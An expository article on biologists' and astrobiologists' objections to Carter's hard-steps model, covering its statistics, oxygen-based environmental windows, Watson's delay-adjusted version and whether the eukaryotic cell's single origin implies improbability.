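# Objections from biologists and astrobiologists to the hard-steps model of human evolution

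## Carter's argument and how the hard-steps model works

The hard-steps model is a statistical explanation of why humans appeared so late in Earth's habitable lifetime, the period during which the planet can support life. Brandon Carter, a physicist at the Paris Observatory, published it in 1983. He argued that human evolution required at least one hard step, an event so improbable that its expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. Most planets like Earth would therefore become uninhabitable before it happened. If Carter was right, intelligent life is extremely rare, even if habitable planets are common. Biologists, geologists and astrobiologists have objected that slow environmental change could also explain why humans appeared late, and that events which look unique may not have been improbable.

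Whether a step is "hard" depends on the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row with one die. This takes 42 throws on average, so a player with hundreds of throws will almost certainly manage it, while a player with a dozen probably will not.

Earth formed about 4.6 billion years ago. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and by recent estimates, complex life has perhaps another 1 to 2 billion years. Humans therefore appeared roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the way through Earth's habitable lifetime. The Sun's lifetime depends on gravity and its supply of hydrogen, while the pace of evolution depends on mutation, selection and accident. Carter saw no reason why two such different processes should take nearly the same amount of time.

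### Three timescales and a selection effect

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared three lengths of time. The first is the time evolution took on Earth, which he put at about 4 billion years. The second is the time available, for which he used the period of about 10 billion years during which the Sun burns hydrogen steadily. The third is the expected time, which is how long evolution would take on average to produce intelligent observers on a planet like Earth if good conditions never ended. Nobody can calculate the expected time from biology, so Carter asked which values would fit the other two times.

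If the expected time for observers to evolve were much shorter than the time available, say 100 million years, they should have appeared when Earth was young. They did not, and Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay, so he rejected fast evolution. He also set aside the possibility that the expected time roughly equals the Sun's lifetime. The expected time is not known even to the nearest power of ten, so such a close match would be a coincidence.

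That left an expected time far longer than the time available. Carter argued that our own existence doesn't refute this, because of a selection effect. Observers always find that their own evolution succeeded, however improbable it was. He compared this to a farmer who sets a mousetrap to learn whether mice or rats are eating the wheat. The trap is too small for rats, so the farmer can't tell from catching a mouse which animal is responsible. Similarly, a planet where evolution failed has no observers to record the failure. On the few planets where very slow evolution succeeds by chance, it must finish before conditions become unfavourable, and it will usually finish late in the available time. Our own late appearance is therefore about what one would expect.

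Carter's argument rests on two premises, and critics attack both. He assumed that the biological and solar timescales are independent. He also assumed that nothing held evolution back, so his case against fast evolution fails if the early Earth could not have supported humans. Carter did consider the environment, and attributed the slowness of evolution to local conditions that kept changing the direction of selection. He calculated that steady selection towards the human form could have produced humans tens of thousands of times faster. But he treated the changes in direction as noise, so his model gives each step a constant chance of occurring per unit of time.

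### The mathematics

If a step has an expected waiting time W, the chance that it happens within a time T is 1 − e^(−T/W). When W is much longer than T, this is nearly T/W. A step with an expected waiting time of 100 billion years has about a 5 per cent chance of happening in 5 billion years.

If human evolution requires n such steps, the chance of completing all of them is the product of n fractions, T/W₁ × T/W₂ × … × T/Wₙ, which grows as Tⁿ. If the steps must come in a fixed order, the chance is divided by the number of possible orders, n × (n − 1) × … × 1, but still grows as Tⁿ. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 32 times the chance of producing observers. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use this power law to predict when advanced life appears across the universe.

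The timing of the steps follows from the same approximation. A hard step is almost equally likely to fall in any million years of the window, because its expected waiting time is much longer than the window. Among the planets that complete all n steps, the dates therefore behave like n points placed at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 pieces. No piece is likely to be longer than any other, so each has an average length of T/(n + 1). On average, the m-th step falls m/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable lifetime, and the last step falls n/(n + 1) of the way through.

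The waiting times W₁ to Wₙ do not appear in the result. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this odd fact in *The Great Filter* (1998) with the example of someone who has one hour to open five locks in sequence by trial and error. The locks have expected opening times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. About one attempt in ten thousand succeeds. In the successful attempts, the two easy locks take 0.0096 and 0.075 hours on average, close to their usual times. The other three take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, and 0.24 hours remain at the end. The last lock takes no longer than the fourth in these attempts, even though its expected opening time is ten times as long.

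We cannot tell from a successful history how difficult its hard steps were. A fossil record with a gap of a billion years before some innovation is what we could see whether one planet in ten or one in a trillion would complete that step. The gaps also vary widely in length, with a standard deviation of at least 76 per cent of the mean, according to Hanson.

### How many steps? It depends on the time left

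If the last of n hard steps occurs on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable lifetime, then dividing the time elapsed by the time remaining gives an estimate of n. In 1983 Carter believed that Earth had about as much time ahead of it as behind it, and concluded that there had been one or two hard steps. This surprised him, because the fossil record had led him to expect a great many. He considered two explanations. Climate might make Earth uninhabitable long before the Sun ran out of hydrogen, or most of the well-known innovations in our ancestry, such as the placenta, might not have been needed for intelligence. He preferred the second explanation, and suggested that the real hard steps were the genetic code and the final growth of the brain.

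Climate modelling has since considerably shortened estimates of how long Earth will remain habitable. As the Sun brightens, warmer and wetter conditions make silicate rock weather faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air until plants have too little to survive. If weathering responds only weakly to temperature, carbon dioxide stays in the air for longer and heat kills the plants instead. Animals would die out soon after plants as food and oxygen ran short, starting with large warm-blooded species. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) therefore treats the death of plants as the end of the period in which intelligent life could evolve.

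How long land plants will survive remains uncertain. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, list a dozen earlier estimates, from 0.1 to 1.3 billion years. Their own estimate is 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, based on newer data that suggest weathering is less sensitive to temperature. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, ran 29 simulations with a three-dimensional climate model and found that simpler models had exaggerated the warming. If weathering is strong, carbon dioxide falls to the conventional starvation limit of 10 parts per million in 1.35 billion years, though some plants might survive below that limit. If weathering is weak, Earth becomes too hot for all land plants in 1.87 billion years.

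The table divides an elapsed time of 4.6 billion years by several values for the time remaining.

| Time left (billion years) | Basis | Share of habitable lifetime already elapsed | Estimate of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The Sun's hydrogen-burning life, as in Carter's 1983 argument | 48% | 0.9 |
| 1.86 | Overheating, Graham and colleagues | 71% | 2.5 |
| 1.35 | Carbon dioxide starvation, Haqq-Misra and Wolf | 77% | 3.4 |
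| 1.0 | The value in Carter's 2007 revision | 82% | 4.6 |

In that revision Carter put n between four and eight. He preferred five if our evolution took place entirely on Earth, and six if life began on Mars and travelled here. Graham and colleagues point out that the newer climate results lower the estimate of n again.

These estimates are loose. The chance that the last of n hard steps falls later than a fraction f of the window is 1 − fⁿ. With 1.86 billion years left, a single hard step would produce observers as late as us on 29 per cent of successful planets, so the lateness of humans cannot rule out n = 1. The revision from two steps to six also barely tested the model, since almost any remaining time corresponds to some value of n. Hanson did make a definite prediction in 1998. He counted seven to nine steps, about 0.3 billion years apart, and so expected about 0.3 billion years to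 remain. The latest estimates of the remaining time are four to six times longer.

### The candidate steps and their spacing

A hard step must be essential to human evolution and improbable in the time available, but nobody can measure that improbability directly. In their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler used uniqueness as a guide. They reasoned that a hard step should have happened only once in the history of life, so image-forming eyes, which evolved perhaps 40 times, are evidently not hard. They recognized that a trait might look unique only because every other lineage that had it died out. They therefore also required that many genes code for the trait, because such a trait would leave traces in the descendants of any lineage that lost it. Whether uniqueness indicates improbability is one of the main points in dispute.

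Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, surveyed the published proposals and found five favourites:

- the origin of life;
- photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which began in bacteria and eventually made the air breathable;
- the eukaryotic cell, the complex cell with a nucleus from which animals, plants and fungi are made;
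- animal multicellularity;
- *Homo sapiens*.

Mills and colleagues, who criticise the model, grant that these candidates fit it rather well. The gaps between the candidates average 0.84 billion years. Depending on the dates used, the shortest gap is 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest is 1.1 to 1.4 billion, so they differ by only a factor of two to three. Supporters of the model commonly count such even spacing in its favour, and some treat it as a further criterion for a hard step.

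The model predicts equal gaps only on average, across many planets, and on any one planet the gaps should be uneven. Five random steps in a habitable lifetime of 5.6 billion years leave six gaps, counting the one before the first step and the one after the last, with a mean of 0.93 billion years. For k random gaps in a total time T, the shortest averages T/k², or 0.16 billion years here, and the longest averages (T/k)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), or 2.3 billion. A typical successful planet would thus have one gap more than ten times as long as another. The four gaps between the five steps would all be within a factor of three of one another only about one time in ten, and within a factor of two about one time in 35.

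The real candidates are therefore spaced somewhat more regularly than hard steps should be. This is at most weak evidence against the model. A simpler explanation is that people chose the candidates partly for their spacing, which produces a regular series. Hanson looked in the fossil record for major innovations at roughly equal intervals, and Carter adopted a list of transitions whose dates matched a six-step scheme.

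Hanson makes a better argument than the evenness alone in Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply to Mills and colleagues. He points out that the typical gap between steps is about as long as the time Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this, and he sees no other explanation except a remarkable coincidence. The argument has some force, although the length of the typical gap depends on how many landmarks one counts. The match was also more striking when Earth seemed to have 1 billion years left, because the estimate of 1.86 billion years is more than twice the average gap.

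### A Bayesian version

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead fixed the number of transitions and used the dates to estimate the waiting times, without assuming that any of them was hard.

In their main calculation, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that the habitable window opened 4.2 billion years ago and will close 1 billion years from now. They date the origin of life to 3.8 billion years ago, the eukaryotic cell to 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction to 1.2 billion and human intelligence to the present. A Bayesian analysis needs a prior, a statement of how plausible each waiting time is before the dates are considered. Theirs treats every power of ten as equally plausible, between about the time a bacterium takes to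 divide and 10¹⁰ billion years. They then computed how well each set of waiting times predicts the dates, and corrected for the selection effect by dividing by the chance that all the transitions would finish inside the window.

The dates are strong evidence against short waiting times, because a transition that normally takes a million years should not have taken a billion, but they are almost no evidence against long ones. Under the prior, there was an 18 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1 in 100 chance of completing all four transitions. The update reduced that probability to 0.03 per cent. It also reduced the probability that the chance exceeds one in a trillion from 39 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

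If the chance of a transition per year is constant, the dates exclude fast transitions, but they cannot distinguish a waiting time of 100 billion years from one of a billion billion. The more extreme claims of rarity therefore depend on how long a waiting time the prior allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate which priors would avoid their conclusion. In a model with three transitions, one would have to rule out in advance any waiting time above about 40 billion years to get even a 10 per cent probability that a planet's chance of success is better than 1 in 10. They consider such a limit unreasonable given how little anyone knows about these transitions. They also tried a version in which rising oxygen held back the later transitions. This made fast rates more plausible, but still left a probability of more than 60 per cent that the chance of success is below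 one in a trillion.

Other findings could overturn the result. A second, independent origin of life or of the eukaryotic cell would rule out extremely long waiting times for that transition, as would the discovery that Earth will stay habitable for far longer than anyone now expects. Adopting the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning about one's own existence under which people should favour hypotheses with more observers, would also reverse the conclusion and make fast transitions likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not adopt it because it has strange consequences, such as near-certainty that the universe is enormous or infinite before any astronomical observations are made.

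Another objection is that the calculation applies to intelligent life on other planets only if such life has to pass through analogous transitions, and Earth's tree of life gives little reason to expect that. Hundreds of lineages outside the eukaryotes have been evolving for as long as ours has, and none of them produced a complex cell, sexual reproduction of our kind or human-like intelligence. Humans chose these transitions from the history of their own lineage, and the dates may be no guide to how life evolves where that lineage never arose. The objection casts doubt on using our own timetable to estimate the odds of intelligence elsewhere, but it does not make such intelligence any more likely.

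Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if a much easier route to intelligence existed, most observers would have evolved that way, and we should expect to find it in our own past. This assumes that we are typical observers. From the same assumption, they make the testable prediction that planets around red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, are less hospitable to complex life than planets like ours by a factor of more than 10,000. Red dwarfs last about a trillion years, so under the power law their planets should otherwise produce far more observers than planets like ours, yet we orbit the Sun.

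## The late arrival of humans: improbable events or a slowly changing environment

Carter rejected fast evolution because he could think of no reason why humans should have been greatly delayed. Geologists can think of several, including a lack of oxygen. Earth's air contained almost none for the first half of the planet's history, and too little for people until about 400 million years ago. Mills and colleagues use this record to propose an alternative to the hard-steps model, in which each candidate step had an environmental window, a period when global conditions allowed the new kind of organism to arise and persist. However easy a step was, it could not happen until its window opened, and it then followed in a time that was short compared with Earth's habitable lifetime. If so, humans came late because their window opened late, and there may have been no hard steps.

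The palaeontologist Andrew Knoll raised a form of this objection in 1985, soon after Carter published his argument. In 1999 the astrophysicist Mario Livio disputed Carter's premise that the Sun's lifetime and the pace of evolution are independent. Mills and colleagues go further by identifying what each candidate step needed and when Earth first provided it.

A window explains why an innovation did not come earlier, but not how it arose. When an external barrier lifts, one would expect several lineages to evolve the innovation at about the same time, yet each candidate step appears to have happened only once. The window account therefore needs a separate explanation for this apparent uniqueness. Mills and colleagues suggest that the first lineage shut out the rest (incumbency) or that extinction erased the evidence of other origins (information loss).

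### When the air became breathable

Until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, the atmosphere held less than 0.001 per cent of today's oxygen. Oxygen then rose permanently above that level in the Great Oxidation Event, but stayed far below modern values for well over a billion years. Mills and colleagues estimate that it reached stable, near-modern levels between 420 and 400 million years ago. *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans* (Wang and Li, 2026) puts this last rise slightly earlier, at 440 to 410 million years ago. It relies on oxygen isotopes in sulphate minerals, which reflect the ancient air more directly than most of the older evidence from ocean sediments.

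The table compares this history with the oxygen requirements that Mills and colleagues collected.

| Organism or activity | Oxygen needed (% of today's level) | Basis of the estimate | When the air first held enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cell | 0.001 to 0.4 | Needs of oxygen respiration and steroid production | About 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Roughly 0.1 to 1 | Mostly the physiology of living animals | Disputed |
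| People | 53 to 59 | Air at the highest permanent settlements | About 420 to 400 million years ago |
| Open fire | About 88 | Conditions for lighting and sustaining a flame | About the same time |

By these figures, humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9 per cent of its history. The figure for fire is less certain, since Wang and Li use a threshold of about 75 per cent for wildfires. This hardly affects the argument, because the air passed both levels during the same rise, and charcoal shows that wildfires were burning by about 420 million years ago.

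The human oxygen threshold is based on people whose ancestors evolved in modern air, but another intelligent animal might manage with less oxygen. Earth could therefore have become habitable for observers in general before it became habitable for *Homo sapiens*.

Oxygen cannot explain the timing of the first two candidate steps, because the origin of life and the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis both happened without it. Mills and colleagues place the opening of the window for life at the point when Earth had oceans and sterilizing meteorite impacts had stopped, between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago. The oldest proposed chemical traces of life are about 3.7 billion years old, so life appeared within 200 to 800 million years of the window opening.

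Mills and colleagues consider whether the temperature of the sea delayed photosynthesis. Isotopes in ancient cherts and laboratory reconstructions of ancient proteins suggest that the early ocean was hotter than 70°C. Cyanobacteria, the bacteria that produce oxygen, cannot grow above 70 to 73°C, so the ocean may have been too hot for them until it cooled. But many climate models give an early ocean of 0 to 40°C, which would have been cool enough. Mills and colleagues suggest that in that case a shortage of land and fresh water may have caused the delay. The window for photosynthesis is therefore little more than conjecture, although all the later windows depend on the oxygen that photosynthesis produced.

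### Did the steps follow soon after their windows opened?

For animals, the answer depends on how much oxygen the air held in the middle of the Proterozoic, the eon from 2.5 to 0.54 billion years ago. Estimates range from 0.01 to 10 per cent of today's level. Kasting and Ji (2025), in *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*, argue for about 10 per cent. Weathering of organic carbon in rocks consumes more oxygen as the level rises, which keeps the level stable. If oxygen had been much scarcer, volcanic gases would have consumed more of it than weathering did, and the atmosphere could then have lost its oxygen altogether. The sulphur isotope record shows no such loss. Wang and Li instead favour 0.1 to 1 per cent from 2.0 to 1.4 billion years ago, rising above 1 per cent between 1.4 and 1.0 billion years ago.

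Lack of oxygen cannot explain the late appearance of large animals if Kasting and Ji are right that the air held enough oxygen for animals more than 1.5 billion years before the first large animal fossils. But if Wang and Li are right, oxygen was close to the minimum animals need for much of that time, which could have delayed them. Even so, oxygen had passed 1 per cent about 400 million years before those fossils.

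The first animals may also have needed more oxygen to evolve than living animals need to survive. Mills and colleagues describe an experiment with snowflake yeast, which grows in simple multicellular clusters. Researchers let it evolve with no oxygen and with 27 and 72 per cent of today's level. The clusters grew much larger with no oxygen and at 72 per cent, but stayed closer to their original size at 27 per cent. A little oxygen may therefore be worse for multicellular life than none. But yeast may be a poor guide, because the single-celled ancestors of animals probably had flagella, whip-like structures whose beating could have carried oxygen into a colony.

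The eukaryotic cell presents a different difficulty, because it needs so little oxygen that Mills and colleagues think the air has held enough ever since the Great Oxidation Event. The oldest widely accepted eukaryotic fossils are 1.67 to 1.63 billion years old, and the oldest that clearly belong to the surviving group are 1.06 to 1.03 billion. The gap between sufficient oxygen and the first eukaryotes is thus at least half a billion years and possibly more than a billion, although fossils give only the latest possible date for an origin. A step with an expected waiting time of half a billion years would not be hard, but a hard step could have left the same gap.

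### Adding delays to the hard-steps model

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the environment held evolution back but keeps the hard steps. Watson, an Earth scientist at the University of Exeter, objects that the original model assumes each step happens instantly and the next can follow at once. A biological invention could take hundreds of millions of years to transform the Earth. He estimates that about half a billion years passed between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation Event, because methane, iron and other substances consumed the oxygen at first.

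Watson finds a second delay of at least 1 billion years after the origin of the eukaryotic cell. During that time eukaryotes diversified into algae, fungi and the forerunners of animals. In his proposed sequence, algae and fungi then formed lichen-like partnerships that colonized the land and sped up the weathering of rock. This removed carbon dioxide from the air and brought on severe glaciations, after which large animals appeared. Other geologists attribute the cooling to the breakup of a supercontinent or to the position of the continents, in which case eukaryotes did not cause it.

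Watson adds these delays to the model as periods when the next step cannot happen. Let T be the habitable lifetime, D the total delay and t the average date of the last step. Cutting the delays out of the timeline leaves a free time of T − D. The last of n hard steps falls on average n/(n + 1) of the way through that free time, as in Carter's model. Putting the delays back gives

t = n(T − D)/(n + 1) + D = (nT + D)/(n + 1).

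Solving for the number of steps gives

n = (t − D)/(T − t).

The numerator is the part of the past in which evolution could proceed, and the denominator is the time remaining. Watson takes a habitable lifetime of about 5.7 billion years and places humans 80 per cent of the way through it, at 4.56 billion years, which leaves 1.14 billion. The last column of the table instead uses 1.86 billion years remaining, the longer climate estimate from Graham, Halevy and Abbot.

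| Total delay (billion years) | Free time before humans (billion years) | n with 1.14 billion years left | n with 1.86 billion years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.56 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 4.2 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With no delay, the best estimate is four hard steps. Watson's delay of 1.5 billion years lowers the estimate to between two and three. He counts the origin of humans as one of these, and suggests photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell for the one or two that remain in the distant past.

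The case with a delay of 4.2 billion years extends Watson's calculation in a way he does not himself, by assuming that the entire wait for human-level oxygen was unavoidable. This stretches the formula, because Watson's delays follow earlier hard steps, while this one would have involved none. A result of 0.3 steps has no literal meaning, but it shows that humans appeared early in the time available to them once the air was breathable. On that assumption, their late arrival would be no evidence for hard steps.

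It would not rule out a hard step either. In this case the human window lasts about 1.5 billion years, and humans appeared 0.36 billion years into it. A single hard step would occur that early on 24 per cent of the planets where it occurred within the window, and two hard steps would both occur that early on about 6 per cent of the planets where both did.

Watson agrees with Mills and colleagues that the environment delayed human evolution, but they disagree about how much of the wait would have occurred regardless of luck. If Earth remains habitable for another 1.14 billion years, the environmental delay must reach 3.4 billion years, more than twice what Watson allows, before the best estimate of the number of hard steps falls to one.

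### How much of the wait was unavoidable?

Living things produced the oxygen, so an environmental window may itself have depended on a hard step. Watson considers oxygen-producing photosynthesis a good candidate for such a step because it couples two light-capturing systems to a unique catalyst that splits water. Only cyanobacteria evolved it, and plants and algae acquired it by absorbing cyanobacteria or their descendants. If its evolution was very improbable, the date of the Great Oxidation Event depended partly on luck, and treating the whole wait for oxygen as a fixed delay would overlook that improbable event.

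Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025), in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, offer a way to distinguish waiting for an improbable event from waiting for the environment to change. They simulated the cycles of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus, and varied the date at which oxygen-producing photosynthesis began. In the simulations, the atmosphere took a billion years or more to oxygenate if photosynthesis began well before about 3.25 billion years ago, but oxygenated almost immediately if it began after about 3 billion years ago.

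The difference comes from phosphorus, a nutrient that reaches the sea mainly from the weathering of continental rock. In the model, oxygenation is rapid once Earth's surface holds more than about 20 per cent of today's phosphorus. If photosynthesis starts earlier, oxygenation stalls because dead organic matter sinks into a deep ocean without oxygen and carries phosphorus into the sediment, and weathering cannot release that phosphorus until the air contains oxygen. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) provides some support from ancient rocks, in which phosphorus levels and carbon isotope ratios rose and fell together during the event.

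If this model is right, the explanation for the delay depends largely on when photosynthesis began. If it began 3.5 billion years ago, it evolved fairly early, and geological conditions then caused a delay of about a billion years, as the window account suggests. An origin shortly before 2.4 billion years ago would mean that the planet had been ready for some time before photosynthesis evolved, which would fit a hard step but would not prove one.

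The evidence does not settle when oxygen-producing photosynthesis began. Horne and colleagues cite genetic estimates that put the water-splitting machinery before 3.5 billion years ago. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* describes chemical evidence for photosynthesis up to about 600 million years before that event, but the oldest fossils that researchers interpret as cyanobacteria are only about 1.9 billion years old. Watson's intermediate date, about 2.9 billion years ago, fits the standard version of the model poorly, because that version implies that oxygenation followed photosynthesis at once. A slower build-up of phosphorus could explain the delay between them.

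A late origin of photosynthesis would also be weaker evidence than it seems that photosynthesis is hard to evolve. Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* that oxygenation is delayed indefinitely in some of the simulations where photosynthesis evolves very early. Observers who need oxygen would then find that photosynthesis evolved late on their own planet, even if it usually evolves early.

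The final rise to near-modern oxygen levels poses the same problem. Wang and Li link it to the spread of plants on land, which increased the burial of organic carbon, leaving more oxygen in the air. Plants are eukaryotes, so on this view the human window could not have opened without the eukaryotic cell, another candidate hard step. Mills and colleagues cite models in which chemical cycles raise oxygen to modern levels without further help once photosynthesis exists. If those models are right, photosynthesis is the only step in the rise of oxygen that could be a hard one.

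Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but do not claim to have falsified it. They grant that their alternative works only if the environmental changes were themselves probable. Their best example is the Great Oxidation Event. Some researchers think it followed photosynthesis within about 100,000 years, and others think it took hundreds of millions of years, perhaps while the planet's interior cooled. On either view, it needed only time. But Earth's mass, composition or distance from the Sun may have been unusually favourable, and nobody knows whether Earth's oxygen rose quickly or slowly compared with similar planets. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that if the rises in oxygen were improbable, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological events.

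A version of Carter's coincidence also arises in the window account. Oxygen took 4.2 billion years to reach the level humans need, or 74 per cent of a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years. A selection effect partly explains why this took nearly as long as the habitable lifetime, since nobody evolves on a planet where oxygen arrives too late, but it does not explain why oxygen did not arrive much sooner.

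As a rough calculation, suppose that oxygenation could take anything from 0.1 billion years upwards, with every power of ten equally likely. Among planets that finish within 5.7 billion years, only about one in thirteen would take at least as long as Earth did. A single hard step would finish that late on 26 per cent of successful planets, and the last of four would do so on 70 per cent. The coincidence modestly favours the hard-steps model, but it disappears if slow processes such as the cooling of the mantle and the growth of continents make oxygenation take billions of years on any Earth-like planet. The link Livio proposed between the star and the pace of evolution would also weaken the coincidence.

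### Oxygen on other planets

The two accounts lead to different predictions about the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Watson considers photosynthesis a hard step, so he expects that astronomers will almost certainly not find a living planet with an oxygen-rich atmosphere, though microbial life may be common. Mills and colleagues expect such atmospheres to be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets. They also predict that signs of technology will be common on planets that are old enough if there are no hard steps.

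Watson suggests that finding oxygen, or the ozone that forms from it, on another planet might falsify the hard-steps hypothesis. It might falsify his version, but it would leave open whether the eukaryotic cell or human intelligence was a hard step. A planet without oxygen would be weak evidence for Watson's version, since the planet might be too young. The test needs a sample of old planets with suitable conditions.

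Oxygen can also build up without life. Ultraviolet light splits water vapour, and if the hydrogen escapes into space, the oxygen can remain. Some reactions on mineral surfaces may also produce oxygen. Watson therefore recommends looking for oxygen together with methane. The two gases react with and remove each other, so finding both implies that something keeps replenishing them. The Galileo spacecraft detected both gases when it observed Earth.

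The test is harder because the easiest small planets to study orbit red dwarfs. Donoghue and colleagues note that oxygen-producing photosynthesis would be more difficult to evolve in the dim, red light of these stars. A lack of oxygen there might therefore be weak evidence about planets orbiting stars like the Sun.

Astronomers have only begun to detect atmospheres on rocky planets that might be habitable. In June 2026 they had still not confirmed one on TRAPPIST-1e, a promising Earth-sized planet about 40 light years away (Crane, 2026, *Atmosfera di casa*). The first detection of an atmosphere on a rocky planet in its star's habitable zone, LHS 1140 b, came the following month (Gohd, 2026, *Astronomers discover 1st atmosphere around a rocky Earth-like planet*). The gas was helium, according to Anderson (2026, *1st atmosphere detected on Earth-like, habitable-zone world*). Helium is not a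 sign of life, and its detection does not favour either account of why humans arrived late.

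## The eukaryotic cell: did it arise only once, and would that show it was improbable?

All cellular life other than eukaryotes is prokaryotic, meaning it belongs to the bacteria or the archaea, two groups of mostly small, simple cells. The eukaryotic cell probably began when an archaeon formed a partnership with a bacterium that came to live inside it. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, the compartments that supply most eukaryotic cells with energy.

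All known eukaryotes descend from one ancestor, which is the main reason for calling the origin of the eukaryotic cell a hard step. But a shared ancestor shows only that one lineage survived, and others may have died out. Similarly, all living people descend through their mothers from one woman, who was one of many women alive at the time. The biologist Eugene Koonin drew this distinction in a review published with Lane's *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*. He called the evidence for a common ancestor overwhelming, but was "not at all convinced" by Lane's argument that the origin was a unique event.

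### Improbable, blocked or lost

Mills and colleagues distinguish three readings of a one-off event:

- It was improbable, as the hard-steps model assumes.
- It was likely, but the first lineage prevented repeats, either through incumbency or by changing the environment. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the oxygen-free conditions in which life began.
- It happened several times, and information loss has hidden all but one of the origins.

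The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij made the case for information loss in 2006. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he reviewed 23 innovations that biologists thought unique, including sex, feathers and the genetic code, and 55 others that had evolved repeatedly. The apparently unique innovations were significantly more likely to date from the Precambrian, which ended about 540 million years ago. Vermeij also examined groups that had acquired a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as a tooth-like structure that some marine snails use to attack prey. Among the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75 per cent contained five or fewer species, and groups that small can easily die out.

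Information loss would produce the clustering in the Precambrian, but the clustering could have other causes. For example, the innovations on which later life depends had to come early, whether they were hard or easy. The sizes of the groups are better evidence that a second origin could disappear, although they cannot show that one did.

Eukaryotes have acquired photosynthetic compartments from cyanobacteria at least twice. The first known acquisition, more than a billion years ago, gave rise to the compartments in plants and most algae. Biologists long treated it as a one-off event, until they recognized that the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* had acquired similar compartments from a different cyanobacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. The amoeba supplies these compartments with proteins from genes in its own nucleus, a hallmark of a true organelle. Biologists know of three photosynthetic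 *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues argue that if those three had lived and died out in the Precambrian, nobody could have recognized a second origin from their fossils.

The same could have happened to early rivals of the eukaryotes. Mills and colleagues suggest that some puzzling mid-Proterozoic fossils may be of organisms that arose from separate mergers of archaea and bacteria, but there is no direct evidence that any of them are.

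*Paulinella* is a less useful guide to how difficult the original merger was, because it was already a eukaryote, and eukaryotes often take in bacteria. In a comment on Sandwalk's *Story-telling and the origin of eukaryotes* (2015), Georgi Marinov noted that prokaryotes very rarely live inside other prokaryotes, and that there was no known case with an archaeon as the host.

Research on how organisms evolved to harvest light has made the case for incumbency more precise. Life has evolved two ways to do this, one using chlorophyll and the other using retinal, a simpler pigment. In *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) modelled how much energy each system captures. Chlorophyll does better in dim light and retinal in bright light, so a crude new system would lose to one or the other at any light level. Harvesting light could therefore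 be easy to evolve even though it has appeared only twice. Burnetti and colleagues suggest that eukaryotes may also have excluded later rivals, but their model does not test this.

Others doubt that incumbency works this way for cells. Marinov argued that a new merger between prokaryotes would not necessarily compete with existing eukaryotes. *Breath-giving cooperation*, a 2017 review of theories about mitochondria, objects that lineages which failed to invade occupied niches should still have left a genetic trace. This objection holds only if some of their descendants survived. *Paulinella* also weakens the case for incumbency, because it acquired photosynthesis when plants and algae were already abundant. They did not prevent its origin, although they may have kept it rare.

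### How much can uniqueness tell us?

The absence of a second origin would be most informative if incumbency had no effect and no evidence had been lost. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a date of 1.8 billion years ago for the origin of the eukaryotic cell. With that date and an expected waiting time of W billion years, the chance of no second origin since then would be e^(−1.8/W) under those conditions.

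| Expected waiting time (billion years) | Chance of no second origin | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 97% |
| 2 | 41% | 59% |
| 5.7 (about Earth's habitable lifetime) | 73% | 27% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The absence of a second origin is good evidence against a waiting time of half a billion years, but it hardly helps decide whether the step was hard. The absence is only 2.4 times as likely with a waiting time of 100 billion years as with one of 2 billion years, which would be too short for a hard step. Incumbency and information loss reduce this difference further, because both also leave a single surviving lineage.

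A confirmed second origin would be much stronger evidence. It would be about 33 times as likely with a waiting time of 2 billion years as with one of 100 billion. The selection effect could not explain it, since our existence required only one origin. A waiting time slightly longer than the habitable lifetime would remain possible, but the extreme versions of the hard-steps model would be very hard to defend. The second lineage would need to be independent, because genes borrowed from existing eukaryotes would have made its origin easier.

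Oxygen-producing photosynthesis, Watson's other early candidate, presents the same problem. Mills and colleagues quote Lenton and Watson's earlier speculation that the first cyanobacteria outcompeted other potential oxygen producers "before they had time to get the biochemistry right".

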